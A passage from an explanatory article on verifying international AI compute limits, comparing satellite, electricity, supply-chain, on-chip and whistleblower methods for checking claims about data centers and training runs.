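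A working data center also differs from CFC-11 production, which was expected to be near zero, because its owner built it to draw 100 MW. An international agreement could create a near-zero baseline, though. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a system they consider sufficient, in which operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and the inspectors keep checking that those chips stay off. If an operator falsely claimed that its chips were off, a thermal camera or an electricity meter could refute the claim by detecting a large load, and no one would have to estimate how many operations the chips had performed.

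Training can also finish before an observer looks. Four proposed international agreements would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The example site would reach the lowest limit in about 3.3 hours and the highest in four and a half months. A satellite that passes once a week might pass 20 times during the longest of these runs, but would probably miss the shortest.

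Investigators identified the operator by tracing a leak to its location. An AI developer, however, can spread one training run over several sites, and each site's share may look unremarkable. Ten 10 MW sites have the same capacity as one 100 MW site, apart from any speed lost in linking them. A single 10 MW site could reach 10²⁵ operations in two weeks.

Satellite searches become much less reliable below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that the test was small, but there are physical reasons to expect the result. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. As chips become more efficient,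 sites of each size can hold more computing power.

Even an analyst who knows a data center's exact location and computing power may not know which developers used it or how much of it each one had. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and according to Epoch, the arrangement for any given data center is often secret.

Finally, someone with authority has to be willing to investigate. The US Justice Department sided with xAI in the dispute over its turbines in Mississippi, and a government that sees AI as a national security matter may be just as reluctant to act on an outsider's evidence about compute.

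### Claims about sites, runs, companies and countries

Outside observation works best for claims about physical sites:

| Claim | Evidence from outside | How far an outsider can test it |
|---|---|---|
| This site is shut down | Heat, water vapor, electricity use | Well, if the load would be large |
| This site has 100 MW of IT power | Cooling equipment, permits, substations | Usually to within a factor of 1.4 |
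| This site only serves finished models | A fast meter on the power supply | Possibly, but only simulations support it so far |
| This run used 8 × 10²⁵ operations | The site's capacity and the run's dates | Only if the claim exceeds the ceiling |
| This company trained nothing above 10²⁶ | Its known sites and chip purchases | Hardly at all |
| This country has no undeclared AI data centers | Satellite searches, electricity use, chip sales | Partly, for sites above about 10 MW |

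A claim about one training run is harder to test than a claim about the whole data center, because the observer has to know which chips the run used and for how long. If a developer reports only a total, outsiders can check almost nothing. If it also names the site, the dates and the number of chips, they can at least check whether these details and the total are consistent.

To test a company's claim, an outsider would have to count all the chips it owns and rents. If the company claims that it trained nothing above a threshold, the outsider would also have to account for every run on those chips. Two companies with identical buildings and a few hundred megawatts each could both make that claim, even if only one were telling the truth.

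A country's claim to have declared all its data centers is easier to disprove, because one undeclared site would be enough, but proving it true is much harder. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

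A million chips in one place would need about 1,000 MW and would be very hard to hide. But 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁵ operations in 17 days at 35% utilization, and 10²⁶ in five and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such sites may not exist, since many of the untraced chips probably belong to small companies that have nothing to hide.

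### What the verification proposals expect from satellites

Proposals for verifying AI agreements rarely rely on satellites alone. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, and all six also include on-site inspectors. One of the six, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), combines satellite, aerial and electricity monitoring with inspections, on-chip mechanisms and a registry of chip locations.

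The main argument for outside observation is that it doesn't require the cooperation of the country under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues include satellite images among the methods with this advantage, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to assess what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. For AI, inspectors could similarly use satellite images to list large sites and compare that list with a country's declaration.

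Observation can be useful even when someone could evade it. Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a data center from satellites would cost a government more and require more people, any of whom might reveal it. This seems right for very large sites but is less convincing for a 5 MW site, which may not need hiding.

Another advantage of meters is that their readings don't come from the operator's own chips and software. The facility meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could detect that training took place, but not how many operations it took. If a site's owner had declared no training, that would be enough to expose a false declaration.

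There is a stronger case against relying on outside observation when the claim is about an amount of compute. Baker and colleagues list satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods that either cover too little to verify any part of an agreement or can clearly be evaded. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three tasks necessary: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and controlling those in known sites. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible first as the limits fall.

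The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is mostly considering large buildings and the other what happens inside them. Finding large buildings will stay useful only while the most capable models need large, concentrated clusters. Shavit's proposal also assumes that they will continue to need them, and he acknowledged in 2023 that researchers disagreed about this. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation, regulators will have to lower their thresholds, and more of the sites that matter will be too small to find.

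### Records from inside the supply chain and the data center

Chip records would cut the error in the power calculation from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.4. If the chipmaker or cloud company confirms that a site holds 48,000 chips of a certain type, nobody has to infer the number from fans or guess the chip's speed, and only utilization remains uncertain. Customs data can also help find undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in a region's chip imports that far exceeds what its declared data centers need.

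Such records are feasible because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the specialized memory they use. But tracking new chips from the factory would not locate those already sold or show how anyone used the chips.

Utility data can help find data centers as well as show when they were busy. A data center's load stays fairly flat, while most shops and offices use much less power at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores also have flat loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a steady 10 MW load is only a reason to look more closely.

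Inspectors could connect these records to particular machines. In the scheme Wasil and colleagues describe, each chip has a unique identifier, which inspectors check against the declared inventory. Inspectors could also examine training records and, where the agreement allows it, arrive at short notice. Countries would have to consent to all this, and a visit alone would show only what was running that day.

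Baker and colleagues propose a kind of bookkeeping to find undeclared work at known sites. An inspector counts the hours that the chips were active, then compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

If the 48,000 chips in the example were active for two weeks, they would provide 16.1 million chip-hours. If the developer declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that run would use only 9.5 million chip-hours at 35% utilization. The other 6.6 million would be enough for another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to just over 10²⁶.

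The developer could reply that its software was inefficient and achieved only 21% utilization, in which case the declared run would account for every hour. The inspector therefore needs to know what utilization was possible, and an honest developer with poor software could fail the test. Rerunning part of the declared work on trusted machines would help establish what the software could achieve. Another difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to avoid storing the results, so they can perform more operations than the model strictly required.

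On-chip measurement would provide much more direct evidence. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced the saved parameters, using methods that keep the model and data confidential. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that no company could leave any out of the inspection.

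With such logs, inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose 2,000 of the 48,000 chips trained an undeclared model. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in 33 days, but because they are only about 4% of the site's chips, their electricity use would be easy to miss in the site's bill. An inspector who read the logs of 100 chips chosen at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 2,000 (1 − 0.958¹⁰⁰). This assumes that the logs cover the right period and that nobody has altered them.

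That assumption is the weak point, because many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions, and therefore suggest separate devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure each chip's power. The most precise version might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a cluster connects to the outside world. This needs far fewer recording points, but somebody still has to check that the declared work explains the recorded traffic.

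Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start much sooner because they need no new hardware. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and some of them would probably know if a declared figure was badly wrong. Nobody knows how many would speak up, and a developer could limit what each person learns. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation could reduce the number of people working on a training run, leaving fewer potential witnesses.
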